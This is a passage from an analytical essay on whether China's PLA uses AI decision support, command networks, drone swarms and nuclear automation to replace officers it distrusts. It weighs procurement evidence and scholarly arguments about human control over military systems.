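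Some of the same researchers later wrote *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues 2026), about a language model for command data. One of their sample questions is about the steps in 定下决心 (reaching a decision), one of the things PLA Daily said some commanders cannot do. In the model's answer, the commander analyzes the enemy and judges the situation before anyone draws up a plan. The answer matches the position on human authority that Lim, in War on the Rocks, found throughout PLA Daily, but it is a textbook answer and is little evidence of how a unit would use the model in combat.

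The National University of Defense Technology developed the system most likely to have left the laboratory. CW Pakistan reports that a team led by Bo Huang described it in March 2026 in *Command Control and Simulation*, which also published the paper on the virtual commander. The system combines language models with live battlefield data, filters out unimportant reports and identifies tactical gaps. The team has reportedly embedded it in a command platform that can support a battalion, which is further than the virtual commander has gone, but this doesn't show that any battalion uses it.

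The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that what appears to be the same system made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults and identified relevant information with over 90 percent accuracy. At that speed, a ten-minute decision would take six or seven minutes, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure. The accuracy figure covers only the sorting of information, so it doesn't support the headline's suggestion that the AI is the better commander. The outlet gives no measure of how good the software's decisions were.

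The developers mean this system to assist battalion commanders, the officers about whom the PLA's complaints are most concrete. Those who had never learned to use a staff might well welcome software that sorts their reports. The virtual commander has much more authority, but only over simulated forces, while the battalion system is closer to real troops and leaves the decision to an officer. The PLA's purchases of planning tools look experimental so far, since CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found mostly small budgets and short deadlines.

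## The PLA's requests for AI decision-support systems

The virtual commander is weak evidence of what the PLA wants to use, because a laboratory can build software that no unit asked for. A request to suppliers is better evidence, because somebody in the PLA plans to spend money. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 study by Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The same three researchers made the argument for substitution in *Foreign Affairs* in March.

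The requests show fairly clearly that the PLA wants software to help people make decisions. They reveal much less about why.

### How the researchers selected the requests

The documents are public notices to possible suppliers, such as open tenders, requests for quotations and advance notices of planned purchases. The researchers searched a larger set of procurement documents for AI-related keywords and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to help judge which ones concerned AI and to translate them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals of the requests they analyzed.

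The study defines "AI-related" broadly, to include any purchase that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run such systems, and the collection or labeling of data. The figure of 9,000 is therefore not a count of AI systems, let alone decision-support systems. The study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and training software to later work. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

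Deadlines were often only three to six months. Budgets were also small, which CSET suggests may mean that the PLA does not expect much of any single project. In three months, a firm might produce a useful map display or forecasting tool, but it could hardly produce a system that a general would trust with a campaign.

The collection contains no classified documents, which limits its value as evidence about the substitution thesis. The PLA probably published these requests partly to attract commercial firms from outside the traditional defense industry. It would be very unlikely to advertise to those firms a machine meant to take decisions away from generals, so the absence of such a machine from public tenders is weak evidence that nobody wants one.

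The study also doesn't show which projects produced working software, how good that software was, or whether any unit uses it. Many requests are vague and others cover several tasks, so the study doesn't count them by task, and decision support might account for fifty requests or two thousand.

Other researchers will have trouble checking the wording of the requests, which are no longer online. CSET omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, though it invites questions about its sources. Readers mostly have short quotations in English, and a translation can hide an ambiguity. CSET warns that 目标, which it usually translates as "target", may in some requests for space technology mean only an object that a program has to detect.

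### Forecasting world events

Several requests are for software that would follow world events by gathering news, social media posts and business data, display major events on a map, and forecast social unrest, political tension or natural disasters. In one request, the PLA asked for "trend prediction for certain types of events", including their likely direction. Another seems to describe several AI models working together on video, images, speech and text from news and government sources.

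This kind of system informs an officer. It might also take over some of the work of analysts who read and summarize foreign newspapers, but it doesn't choose a response to the unrest it predicts.

Leaders in Beijing could bypass their officers by using a forecasting system instead of the officers' reports. Because the software relies heavily on public data, it would give a second opinion about the outside world to a leader who suspects his intelligence staff of telling him what he wants to hear. It would be much less useful for checking the readiness of his own missile brigades, because that still depends on the reports that Lim distrusts.

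Public data is also vulnerable. Bresnick and his colleagues point out in their *Foreign Affairs* essay that an enemy can flood social media with false signals or disrupt the companies that sell satellite images. A leader who stopped listening to his officers because they might mislead him could end up depending on sources that a foreign intelligence service can manipulate more easily.

### Planning for commanders

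At least one request is for a system to help operational-level commanders, who run campaigns rather than single battles, with "programmatic planning" in response to major events. The English phrase might mean that software drafts the plan, or that it leads a staff through a fixed planning procedure. Other requests concern allocating resources, setting military objectives and coordinating operations on land, at sea and in the air.

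Of the requests that CSET describes, the one for "programmatic planning" most closely matches the PLA's complaints about its commanders. The "five incapables" include an inability to decide on an operation, which a planning tool might help with. The tool would inform the commander and replace part of his staff's work, but nothing in the published description indicates that its plan would take effect without his approval. This suggests that the leadership still intends to rely on operational commanders.

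The system could still constrain the commander if his superiors also saw its recommendations, but nothing that the researchers quote indicates whether they would.

### Controlling 80 aircraft at once

The request that goes furthest toward removing people concerns the control of autonomous systems. The PLA wanted to control more than 80 airborne assets simultaneously, over distances of more than 200 miles. With one ground pilot per aircraft, 80 aircraft would need 80 pilots at a time. If each operator could supervise, for example, 20 aircraft, four operators would be enough. The system would replace most of the operators and bypass any junior officer who used to pass orders on to them.

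The system wouldn't replace the officer in charge of the control station, who would have more power than before. Beijing is roughly a thousand miles from Taiwan, so a system with a range of only a little over 200 miles would have to be based at a headquarters near the coast. Satellites or relay aircraft could extend the link to the capital, but the published description doesn't mention this.

CSET also describes a request for a "collaborative tactical cloud" that would connect reconnaissance with supporting fire and respond quickly. Such a network can send a target's position from a drone straight to a missile battery, bypassing a headquarters that used to relay it, though an officer might still have to approve the shot.

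Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern the first three of the six steps in American targeting doctrine: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, and tracking it. A few concern the last step, assessing the damage. The study reports no concentration of requests for the two steps in between, choosing the weapon and the moment and then attacking, where an officer decides to use force. Those functions may appear in classified contracts or in the weapons requests that the study leaves out, but the targeting requests it covers are mostly for informing the person who decides.

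### Watching people instead of replacing them

The PLA's requests for software to monitor people fit distrust of personnel better than its requests for planning tools do. One was for software to find out whether a phone's owner had gambled, by recovering data from deleted apps and analyzing payments on WeChat and Alipay. Another was for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. A third was for "scoring of and early warning about personnel", based on the dangerous websites they had registered on.

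CSET can't tell whether the PLA intends to monitor its own members, Chinese civilians or foreign spies. The researchers think some of the surveillance tools may be for watching soldiers to guard against insider threats, and the word "personnel" in one request fits that reading.

The PLA may be using AI much as it uses political commissars, to watch people who keep their jobs. But the requests don't necessarily reflect doubts about political loyalty. Any army would want to know if a radar technician owed gambling debts to criminals, because he would be easy to blackmail. The published descriptions also don't distinguish generals from privates.

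### How the claim about distrust changes

The study and the *Foreign Affairs* essay link decision support to the weakness of PLA officers in four places, each time in different words.

| Where the claim appears | Who has doubts | About what | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET study, summary | The PLA | "Perceived weaknesses" in its officers | The PLA "views" decision support as a way to compensate |
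| CSET study, takeaways | The PLA | Its officers' decision-making skills | The PLA "may be particularly interested" in decision support |
| *Foreign Affairs* essay, on procurement | Political and military leaders | The chain of command, which they "do not trust" | Decision support can help them anticipate an enemy's movements |
| *Foreign Affairs* essay, on the United States | The essay's authors, who call the officers "weak, inexperienced" | The officers' ability | The PLA "may be tempted" to use decision support as an alternative |

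The word "views" in the summary makes the motive sound like an established fact about what the PLA thinks, but the takeaways, 29 pages later, present it only as a possibility. Many readers will see only the stronger version, which CSET repeats on its web page for the study. The takeaways qualify only the claim about what the PLA wants from the software. They still state that the PLA lacks trust in its officers' skills.

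The note to that sentence in the takeaways cites an essay, not a request. Bresnick, one of the study's authors, published the essay in *Foreign Affairs* on 31 December 2024. CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), a short notice of the essay under the same title, describes the essay's subject as China's push for military AI and the challenges that remain, and doesn't mention officers. Neither the study nor the March essay repeats whatever evidence Bresnick gave in 2024 for the PLA's lack of trust. The claim about motive therefore comes from his earlier analysis, and the study doesn't identify any further support for it in the 9,000 requests.

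The March essay makes this harder to see. Its paragraph on decision support begins with what procurement documents show about Beijing's interest in the technology, then immediately states that China's leaders do not trust the chain of command. A reader could easily assume the documents show the distrust too.

The kind of distrust also becomes less clear. The study refers to decision-making skills, which are a matter of competence. Not trusting a "chain of command" could mean doubting its ability or its loyalty. But the same sentence adds a worry that the PLA will be overmatched in a fast-moving conflict, which again suggests competence. The essay doesn't mention the purges, which Lim added to the argument in August.

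The essay most naturally reads as a warning that weak officers might follow the software too readily, rather than as evidence that Xi plans to get rid of them. The word "alternative" does suggest replacing officers, not just compensating for their weaknesses. But the essay is about decision support, and the danger it goes on to describe is overreliance on the computer's output.

In an October 2025 chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Meia Nouwens, a specialist on the Chinese military at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, wrote that if corruption continues in the PLA's high ranks, its leaders "could seek" AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. She offers this as a conditional implication for policymakers, not as a finding from a Chinese document. Her summary also lists political risk among the obstacles to AI-enabled command, so worries about control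 could slow the technology as well as encourage it.

### Other armies buy similar tools

The American military has many experienced officers and is buying much the same kind of software. The *Foreign Affairs* essay names several of its programs. Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is for planning joint operations. Palantir's Maven Smart System supports targeting and helps commanders follow a battle, and the Joint Fires Network does related work for the US command in the Indo-Pacific. Some PLA requests looked "strikingly similar" to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the command centers, troops and weapons of all its services. The study also cites Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and Ukraine's Delta.

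These armies all have more data than their staffs can read and want to act faster than their enemies. The PLA has the same reasons to want AI decision support. It also has an official instruction, since China's 2017 national AI plan called for AI to provide "strong support" to command and decision-making. A procurement office could have issued every planning request in the collection to carry out that plan, without having any opinion about the officers who would use the software.

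Such purchases are weak evidence of distrust, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent probability that distrust of officers drives the PLA's purchases. Suppose also that an army that distrusts its officers has a 95 percent chance of asking for planning software, and one that trusts them has a 90 percent chance. After seeing the requests, the analyst should raise the probability of distrust to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. More requests of the same kind help only if a distrustful army would publish noticeably more of them, and nobody can tell whether that is the case without counts by task.

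The study does find differences between the two countries. It reports that, in addition to planning and targeting tools, the PLA is developing systems to follow international news, identify the political views of foreign populations, predict unrest and manipulate what adversaries think. This difference in emphasis is real but has little to do with officers, since software that predicts unrest abroad doesn't help a brigade commander who can't deploy his troops. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because the study's notes cite a 2025 Defense One article whose headline describes AI helping the Pentagon move toward "predicting threats".

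The essay also contrasts how people use the software. It notes that American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" by trained and experienced personnel, whereas the PLA might rely on machines because its people are weaker. This difference would matter a great deal if it exists, but purchase requests are poor evidence for it. Two armies could buy the same program, and one might train its commanders to question it while the other punished them for ignoring it. Evidence would have to come from training manuals, exercises and the treatment of officers who reject a recommendation. PLA Daily, at least, repeatedly tells commanders that the final decision is theirs.

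In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Bresnick writes that the PLA's centralized decision-making may inhibit its use of AI decision support. He doesn't explain how, but one possible reason is that a planning tool is of little use to a brigade commander who has to wait for permission before acting on its advice. A leadership that centralizes decisions because it distrusts its officers may therefore get less from the software than one that trusts them.

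### What the authors could reply

Probasco and her colleagues acknowledge that many militaries are investing in decision support, and claim only that the PLA has a particular reason to want it. Their best reply is that American and Chinese generals may both need help with too much data, but an American general has probably fought in a war and a Chinese general almost certainly hasn't. The PLA has complained for years that its commanders lack certain skills. If it then buys software that does part of the same work, it is reasonable to suspect a connection, even if every other army buys the software too.

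PLA units rarely state their motives in tenders. A unit that wants a planning program describes the functions, the deadline and the qualifications bidders need. It has no reason to tell a software company that its colonel plans badly, and the colonel might be the person who signs the request.

This is a good defense of the claim about competence. Chinese sources independently support the premise, and the modest conclusion is that officers' weakness makes a tool everyone wants somewhat more attractive to the PLA. The defense is much less effective for the claim about loyalty. The complaints about commanders' skills don't mention loyalty, and a planning tool does little to restrain a disloyal general.

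Researchers could also test this reply. If weak officers are a special reason for buying decision support, requests should be most common at the levels of command that the PLA criticizes most. If political distrust matters, requests should increase wherever there has just been a purge. The Rocket Force's leaders were purged in 2023, within the period the study covers, so researchers with the documents could compare that service's requests before and after the purge with those of the other services. They would have to interpret the result carefully, because the Rocket Force probably keeps more of its purchases secret and a unit may plan a purchase long before it publishes the request. But the comparison would be better evidence than the general observation that the PLA wants decision support.

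### What direct evidence would look like

In the requests that CSET quotes, the PLA asks for AI as an aid, and as a replacement mainly for operators and some staff work. None of these requests mentions weakness in officers or gives loyalty or political control as a reason for automating command. CSET's researchers quote only a small part of a very large collection, so other requests might mention these concerns. But the researchers had strong reason to quote any request that complained about commanders, since it would have supported their claim much better than an earlier essay.

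Some kinds of wording would be much more informative. The examples below are invented.

| Wording in a request | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Assist brigade commanders who have difficulty forming a plan" | Doubt about competence, with AI as help |
| "Issue orders to units if the commander does not respond within 60 seconds" | Partial replacement, possibly just for speed |
| "Alert higher headquarters when a commander departs from the recommended plan" | Supervision, because of doubts about competence or loyalty |
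| "Execute orders from the Central Military Commission even if a local commander cancels them" | An attempt to bypass officers, probably because of doubts about loyalty |

The wording about the CMC would come closest to directly supporting the thesis that authoritarian rulers use obedient machines to replace officers they distrust. But it could also reflect fear that an enemy might capture a headquarters and cancel its orders. A request that also mentioned disloyal or unreliable commanders would remove most of the doubt. A request for an ordinary log of who gave which order would be far weaker evidence, because any army needs one to investigate accidents.

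By the earlier arithmetic, a single request of this kind could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose an army that distrusts its officers has a 5 percent chance of publishing such a request, and one that trusts them has a 1 percent chance. Finding a request would raise an analyst's estimate that the army distrusts its officers from 50 percent to about 83 percent. Failing to find one would lower the estimate only to about 49 percent, because even a distrustful army would almost always keep such a request secret.

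## Automated command and uncrewed weapons in place of officers' initiative

The purchase requests that CSET quotes leave commanders in charge, but Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who served twice as a military attaché in China, thinks Xi wants them to use less judgment. Wortzel argues in *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024) that Xi encourages innovation in weapons and technology, but not creative thinking that might depart from Party guidelines. In his view, officers and soldiers therefore don't need the flexibility to interpret their commander's intent, and must "increasingly follow centrally directed orders and depend on automated decisionmaking" to run operations.

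This comes close to the substitution thesis, but the officers keep their posts, and Wortzel doesn't say that Xi wants automation because he distrusts them.

Wortzel's evidence is thin. He relies mostly on a 2013 speech in which Xi told political commissars to keep the PLA under the CMC's command and to raise its scientific and technological level. Wortzel points out that Xi did not urge anyone to use initiative or understand a commander's intent. But the speech was about Party building, so the omission is not very surprising, and two years later PLA Daily was criticizing commanders for failing to understand their superiors' intent. Wortzel's sentence about automated decision-making has no reference of its own, and the nearest notes cite an American overview of Chinese military modernization and a 2014 news report on realistic training. He also moves quickly from saying AI will "assist" with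 decisions to saying officers won't need flexibility, although they would still have to judge when the AI is wrong.

### PLA officers who argue for initiative

Much of Wortzel's paper is about PLA officers who want officers to have more initiative. In 2022 four of them published an article on mission command in *China Military Science*, the journal of the academy that advises the CMC on doctrine. One was an assistant chief of staff in a group army, and another worked at the Joint Operations College, where engineers designed the virtual commander. The four traced mission command through US Army manuals, starting with the 1905 regulations, under which leaders were not to tell subordinates how to carry out an order. They argued that Western armies benefit from the spirit and initiative of junior leaders.

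The four officers also cited Engels for the view that people's will and bravery, not weapons, win wars, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to replace officers with machines. Wortzel thinks they quoted Engels, Mao and Xi to protect themselves from political criticism. He is probably right, but they also borrowed Xi's idea that leaders must use initiative and encourage it in subordinates. Xi's message is therefore more mixed than Wortzel suggests.

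Wortzel found similar ideas in a 2021 PLA Daily article by Dong Wei on how to create the right atmosphere for mission command. In a 2018 missile drill, trainee sergeants ran a whole firing unit themselves, whereas in earlier drills they had only carried out the instructor's orders at their own positions. PLA Daily called the change a "baby step".

Researchers disagree about how far the PLA has accepted mission command. SWP says doctrine prescribes it, while Wortzel finds no formal acceptance and notes that a 2015 manual on ground operations calls for flexible commanders without mentioning the concept. In a summary of their RAND report *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, which draws on Chinese military writings, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) expect adoption to be "uneven and incomplete". *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (Defense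 News, 2025) lists special forces and warships in distant waters among the units trying it. Beijing would find such units hard to direct in detail anyway.

Mission command and automation are partly rival solutions to the same problem. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues find that the PLA expects new technology and large volumes of data to place growing demands on human decision-makers in future wars. The leadership could let junior officers make more of the decisions or let software make them. The RAND team warns that units with more authority but no better discipline might act aggressively and in their own interest, which is a reason to hesitate about relying on officers. That worry combines doubts about competence and loyalty, but it comes from American researchers, not a Chinese text.

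### How a command network removes discretion

An officer can lose discretion without autonomous weapons or software that makes decisions. Suppose a destroyer captain has orders to keep foreign ships out of an area. If he can only report by radio every few hours, he decides how close to sail and when to issue a warning. Once a data link sends his radar picture to headquarters, an admiral there can dictate his course, his speed and the wording of the warning, and can see within seconds whether he complies. The captain still commands the ship but makes few of the decisions.

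The network also weakens the usual argument for delegation. According to a text on mission command translated by the China Maritime Studies Institute (2025), superiors delegate because front-line units often know more about their own area. If headquarters has radar pictures from a captain's ship and ten others, it may know more than he does, though it still won't know that his crew has gone two nights without sleep.

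Kikuchi (2025), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, explains that commanders who don't trust their subordinates tend to prescribe in detail how they should carry out a mission, and that better communications make this easier. But Kikuchi is writing about the American military, where command can become centralized without a government that fears a coup. The US Air Force became the most centralized of the American services largely because aircraft are scarce and depend on one another. A bomber flying from the United States to the Middle East needs a tanker from one command and directions from a radar aircraft under another, so somebody has to coordinate them.

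Kareem Korayem, an independent researcher, applies the argument to the PLA in Small Wars Journal's *Why Xi’s Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA’s Effectiveness* (2026). He argues that junior officers who know Beijing can see what they see will, without being ordered to, pass decisions upward rather than act on their own, to escape political risk. He adds that PLA analysts recognize that broken communications can cripple centralized command, but seem to prefer giving senior officers better information over delegating more. If so, this is better evidence for central control than anything in Wortzel's paper. However, Korayem describes no unit in which the network had this effect, so his claim about junior officers is a plausible inference from their incentives.

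The PLA began building its command networks long before Xi took power, so his distrust of his generals can't be why it started, though it might affect how headquarters uses the networks. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces them to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai set up a pilot project in the missile force. The military later laid underground fiber-optic cables, launched communications satellites and introduced data links probably modeled on American and NATO ones. In 2016 it opened joint command centers for the CMC and the theater commands, and in 2024 it created an Information Support Force to run the networks.

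Kania also disputes the idea that the PLA is too rigid to adapt. She describes an army that centralizes strategic command but wants front-line commanders to use "subjective initiative" (主观能动性) in uncertain conditions. In her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, she argues that Chinese leaders vary the balance between political control and autonomy by domain and level of war, depending on the risks and benefits. This is a good reply to Wortzel, who treats the Party's control as close to a single, fixed obstacle, but a weaker one to Korayem, because an army can train its officers to use initiative and still make them afraid to use it.

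Networks also allow what RAND calls skip-echelon command, in which a senior commander bypasses intermediate headquarters and orders a lower unit directly. This takes discretion away from the officers in between without giving any to the junior officer.

Somebody at the top has to make all these decisions. If 60 units each referred one decision an hour to headquarters and each decision took five minutes, to use invented numbers, that would be 300 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep five people busy without a break. Xi can't do it himself, so much of the discretion taken from captains goes to staff officers in the capital or at theater headquarters, whom he may trust no more than the captains. Software that wrote detailed orders would reduce the number of staff officers he needs, which would be the clearest political use of Wortzel's automated decision-making.

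### Who loses discretion to a drone swarm

In January 2026 Chinese state television disclosed details of a drone-swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports the PLA's claim that one soldier can control more than 200 drones. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense company, claims that one person can control its swarm of 96 drones.

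If the PLA would otherwise have assigned a pilot to each of the 200 drones, the swarm removes 199 people who could have hesitated or refused. If the swarm replaces a barrage of rockets, which have no pilots, it takes away nobody's discretion.

The remaining soldier can't closely supervise all 200 drones, since checking each for ten seconds would take more than half an hour. Software must therefore do most of the flying. It may also assign targets, though the news reports don't make clear whether the soldier approves each one. The unit commander still decides whether to launch, and he gains power because he needs fewer people's cooperation, as with the requested system for controlling 80 aircraft.

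Uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters have a similar effect. China showed jets apparently designed for this role at its September 2025 parade. According to an April 2023 article in PLA Daily, the uncrewed aircraft in such a team should keep formation and avoid threats automatically, and carry out orders from the crewed aircraft "relatively autonomously" (相对自主地). The lead pilot would therefore command machines instead of the pilots who would have flown beside him. The article gives operational reasons for this design and describes the autonomy of uncrewed platforms as still low.

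*“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an AI weapon. A single weapon may also allow several kinds of control. A senior Chinese missile designer told an interviewer that commanders would be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time, fire them and leave them alone, or give them new tasks in flight. An observer could know that the PLA has such a missile without knowing which of these options its commanders are allowed to use.

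The people these systems replace are mostly pilots, crews and operators. Xi has been removing generals, and a drone doesn't do a general's job.

### When the link fails

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can both follow orders from headquarters while communications work, but they behave differently once an enemy jams the link.

A remotely piloted drone that stops responding to its operator may circle, fly home or crash, depending on its programming. Kania reported in 2020 that the designer of the GJ-1, an armed Chinese air force drone, says it can land by itself in unexpected conditions. This function replaces a pilot's judgment about landing, but not about whom to attack.

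CETC's engineers claim much more for their swarm. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a 2026 state media video in which they say that "even with zero signal" the drones know how to complete the mission together. Suppose an officer sends such a swarm to disable patrol boats around an island, and the link fails on the way. When the drones arrive, two of the boats are towing a damaged ferry full of passengers. With no officer able to instruct it, the software must either treat the boats as targets or leave them alone. What happens to the ferry then depends on the software, even if it only applies a rule that an engineer wrote the year before.

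The designers have to choose in advance what the drones do if they lose their signal. If the drones return to base, an enemy can turn back the whole swarm by jamming the signal. If they continue, the leadership can't withdraw its order.

Whether a drone that loses its signal should continue its attack or return depends on how likely it is that the leadership would now want to stop the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack the leadership still wants has a value of 1, an attack it no longer wants has a value of -50 because it widens the war, and returning has a value of 0. Continuing is better only if the chance that the attack has become unwanted is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. If an unwanted attack has a value of -5 instead, the threshold is 1 in 6, or about 17 percent. On the first night of an invasion, with the leadership already committed, the chance may be well under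 2 percent. During a standoff with negotiations under way, it could easily be higher. A ruler could therefore reasonably forbid drones to continue without a signal during a standoff and allow it a week later, once war has begun.

At United Nations talks in 2018, China's delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania lists "impossibility of termination" among the features in China's definition of these weapons. A swarm that continues with zero signal cannot be stopped while the signal is missing. The ban would probably not cover such a swarm, however, because the definition also includes features such as indiscriminate effect and learning beyond human expectations. PLA writers have also worried about losing control. A May 2020 article in PLA Daily warned that human supervision could weaken greatly, or even end, as AI spreads from tactics to strategic decisions.

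A crewed unit that loses contact can also let its officer decide what to do. In a later article, Wortzel cites a Chinese book that recalls a Communist victory of 1948 in which senior leaders did not fully grasp the operation, but their subordinates knew to "charge the gunfire". Mission command is meant to prepare officers for such moments. It doesn't guarantee that they will do what the leadership wants, but an officer can at least notice unexpected circumstances, such as patrol boats towing a ferry.

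| System | Who loses discretion while the link works | What happens when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Command network | The unit commander, to headquarters | He uses his own judgment or waits |
| Remotely piloted drone | Perhaps the pilot, whom superiors can watch more closely | The drone stops obeying |
| Uncrewed aircraft flying with a crewed fighter | The pilot who would have flown it | It follows programmed rules or goes home |
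| Swarm with one operator | The pilots who would have flown the drones separately | It goes home, or continues and nobody can stop it |

### A centralizing version and an autonomous version

The substitution thesis has two versions, and the difference between them matters when communications are lost. In the centralizing version, a ruler who distrusts his officers uses networks and remote control to move their decisions up to people he trusts more. In the autonomous version, he lets machines make those decisions. Both reduce officers' discretion, but in the autonomous version the ruler also gives up some control of events as they happen.

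The centralizing version is compatible with the reluctance thesis, because a party reluctant to delegate decisions to machines can still buy data links that carry human decisions. Only the autonomous version contradicts the thesis. Command networks help Beijing give orders, whereas swarms are useful partly because they can operate without orders. Evidence that the PLA has built better networks therefore can't be combined with evidence that it has built independent swarms to support a single claim about obedient machines.

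The PLA's developers don't always prize obedience in software. Kania cites a 2020 article from the National University of Defense Technology about War Skull II, a wargaming program. The article's headline describes a move from "waiting on instructions" to "taking the initiative". This appears to be praise for the program, and initiative is also what reformers want from junior officers.

Any army that expects jamming might combine the two versions, so a combination is weak evidence of distrust. How an army prepares its officers for jamming is more informative. According to Kikuchi, the US Navy and Air Force formally adopted mission command partly because they expected China and Russia to attack their communications. He stresses that mission command depends on mutual trust between commanders and subordinates. An army without that trust has a stronger reason to rely on machines when the link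 fails, or it may accept that units will stop and wait. Korayem predicts that PLA units will wait for authorization that never arrives.

Exercises could help decide between these possibilities. If the PLA cuts a brigade's communications and rewards the commander for carrying on, it is practicing mission command. If it tells him to hold his position while the drones finish the attack, that fits the autonomous version of the thesis.

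### Commanders, commissars and fast machines

Wortzel argues in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024) that the Party's own system may prevent AI from speeding up command, even if Xi wants it to. Like Jones and colleagues, he warns that disagreements between commanders and commissars can slow a unit, and he adds that commanders are afraid to act without the commissar's approval. He thinks this may become a bigger problem as AI systems require rapid, decentralized responses. In his earlier paper, he writes that the commissar tends to dominate because he controls promotions and keeps the files on the commander's political reliability. A commander who wants to reject the software's advice may then have to justify himself to the commissar.

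The effect depends on the speed of the fighting. A May 2021 article in PLA Daily estimated that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War and ten minutes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a commander and a commissar need five minutes to agree, the delay barely affects a three-day cycle but makes a ten-minute cycle 50 percent longer. The same article called decisions based only on commanders' experience "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓), but attributed this to the mass of fast-changing data and did not mention disloyalty.

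Some analysts defend the dual system. Vermilion China's *Top 3 Differences Between the US Military & the PLA We Must All Understand* describes it as a division of labor that lets a unit keep fighting after it loses a leader. This helps when an enemy is trying to kill commanders, but it doesn't speed up agreement between the two leaders while both are alive. The rule that a commander may act alone in an emergency answers Wortzel more directly, if commanders dare to use it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect dual command to slow decisions even if Beijing fully embraces mission command, and think micromanagement could leave front-line units with autonomy "in name only".

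PLA advocates of mission command would reply that Beijing can decentralize execution and keep a high level of Party control "when it matters", as Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News. Automation might allow something similar if the Party committee approved the rules of engagement before a battle, while there is time to argue, and software then applied them without consulting anyone. This would fit the proposal by Sheng and colleagues in PLA Daily to do the main work of command earlier. But they also want the software to refer low-confidence cases to a person, and in a PLA unit that might mean a commander and a commissar who have only seconds to agree.

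## Nuclear forces in the Soviet Union and China

If distrust leads rulers to replace officers with machines anywhere, it should be in nuclear forces, where disobedience is most dangerous. An officer who refuses a genuine launch order could leave his country unable to retaliate, and one who launches without an order could start a nuclear war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green call this the "always-never dilemma" in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on command and must never launch otherwise, and no organization can fully guarantee both.

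A machine's mistakes also do the most harm in nuclear forces. In the earlier worked example, if carrying out a wrong order does 1,000 units of harm instead of none, officers do better than the machine when more than about one order in 2,850 is wrong.

A ruler can use machines to address either half of the dilemma, that officers might launch without orders or that they might fail to launch when ordered. A lock that requires a code from the capital stops an officer from launching on his own. Like a commissar, it constrains him without replacing him. To guard against officers who might refuse, or who might already be dead, a ruler needs a machine that can launch without them. The substitution thesis predicts this second kind of machine, so widespread use of locks would not confirm it.

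From 1958, a special directorate of the Soviet Defense Ministry held most nuclear warheads in its own storage sites, away from the units that would fire them, and would release them only on orders from the high command, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Podvig traces the original centralization to the first bombs, which specialists had to assemble from components, so it did not necessarily begin as distrust of the missile and bomber units. Once missiles sat in silos with their warheads installed, designers relied more on technical barriers. In peacetime, the launch system physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a "preliminary command". The designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

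### Fear of a coup and fear of a first strike

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green make the loyalty argument in two sentences of their introduction, in a passage on uncrewed bombers and other uncrewed launch platforms. They write that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents can maintain ...", and that this could especially attract a regime that fears a coup or interference by its military elite. In a hypothetical force of 50 bombers with crews of four, 200 people could refuse an order or join a plot. If ten people in one building controlled the same bombers, the leader would have only those ten to choose and watch, but a plotter would also have only ten people to win over.

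The passage includes no example of a regime that has done this. Horowitz and colleagues have a different main explanation for nuclear automation. They expect a country to accept risky automation when it fears that an enemy's first strike would leave it unable to retaliate. A country confident that enough of its weapons would survive has little to gain from a faster or more automatic system, and would still risk an accident by adopting one.

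A leader who fears a first strike wants a system that can work after he is dead, while one who fears a coup wants a system that works only while he is alive and giving the orders, because otherwise someone else would control the weapons after his death. These designs are nearly opposite, so the design of a real system can be evidence of its purpose even when nobody has written the purpose down.

Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, fits better with fear of a first strike than with distrust of officers. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defenses and did not mention submarine crews who might refuse to fire. The torpedo would also limit his control. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that, at its reported top speed, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If the Kremlin had no way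 to recall it, it could destroy a city a day after Putin agreed to a ceasefire.

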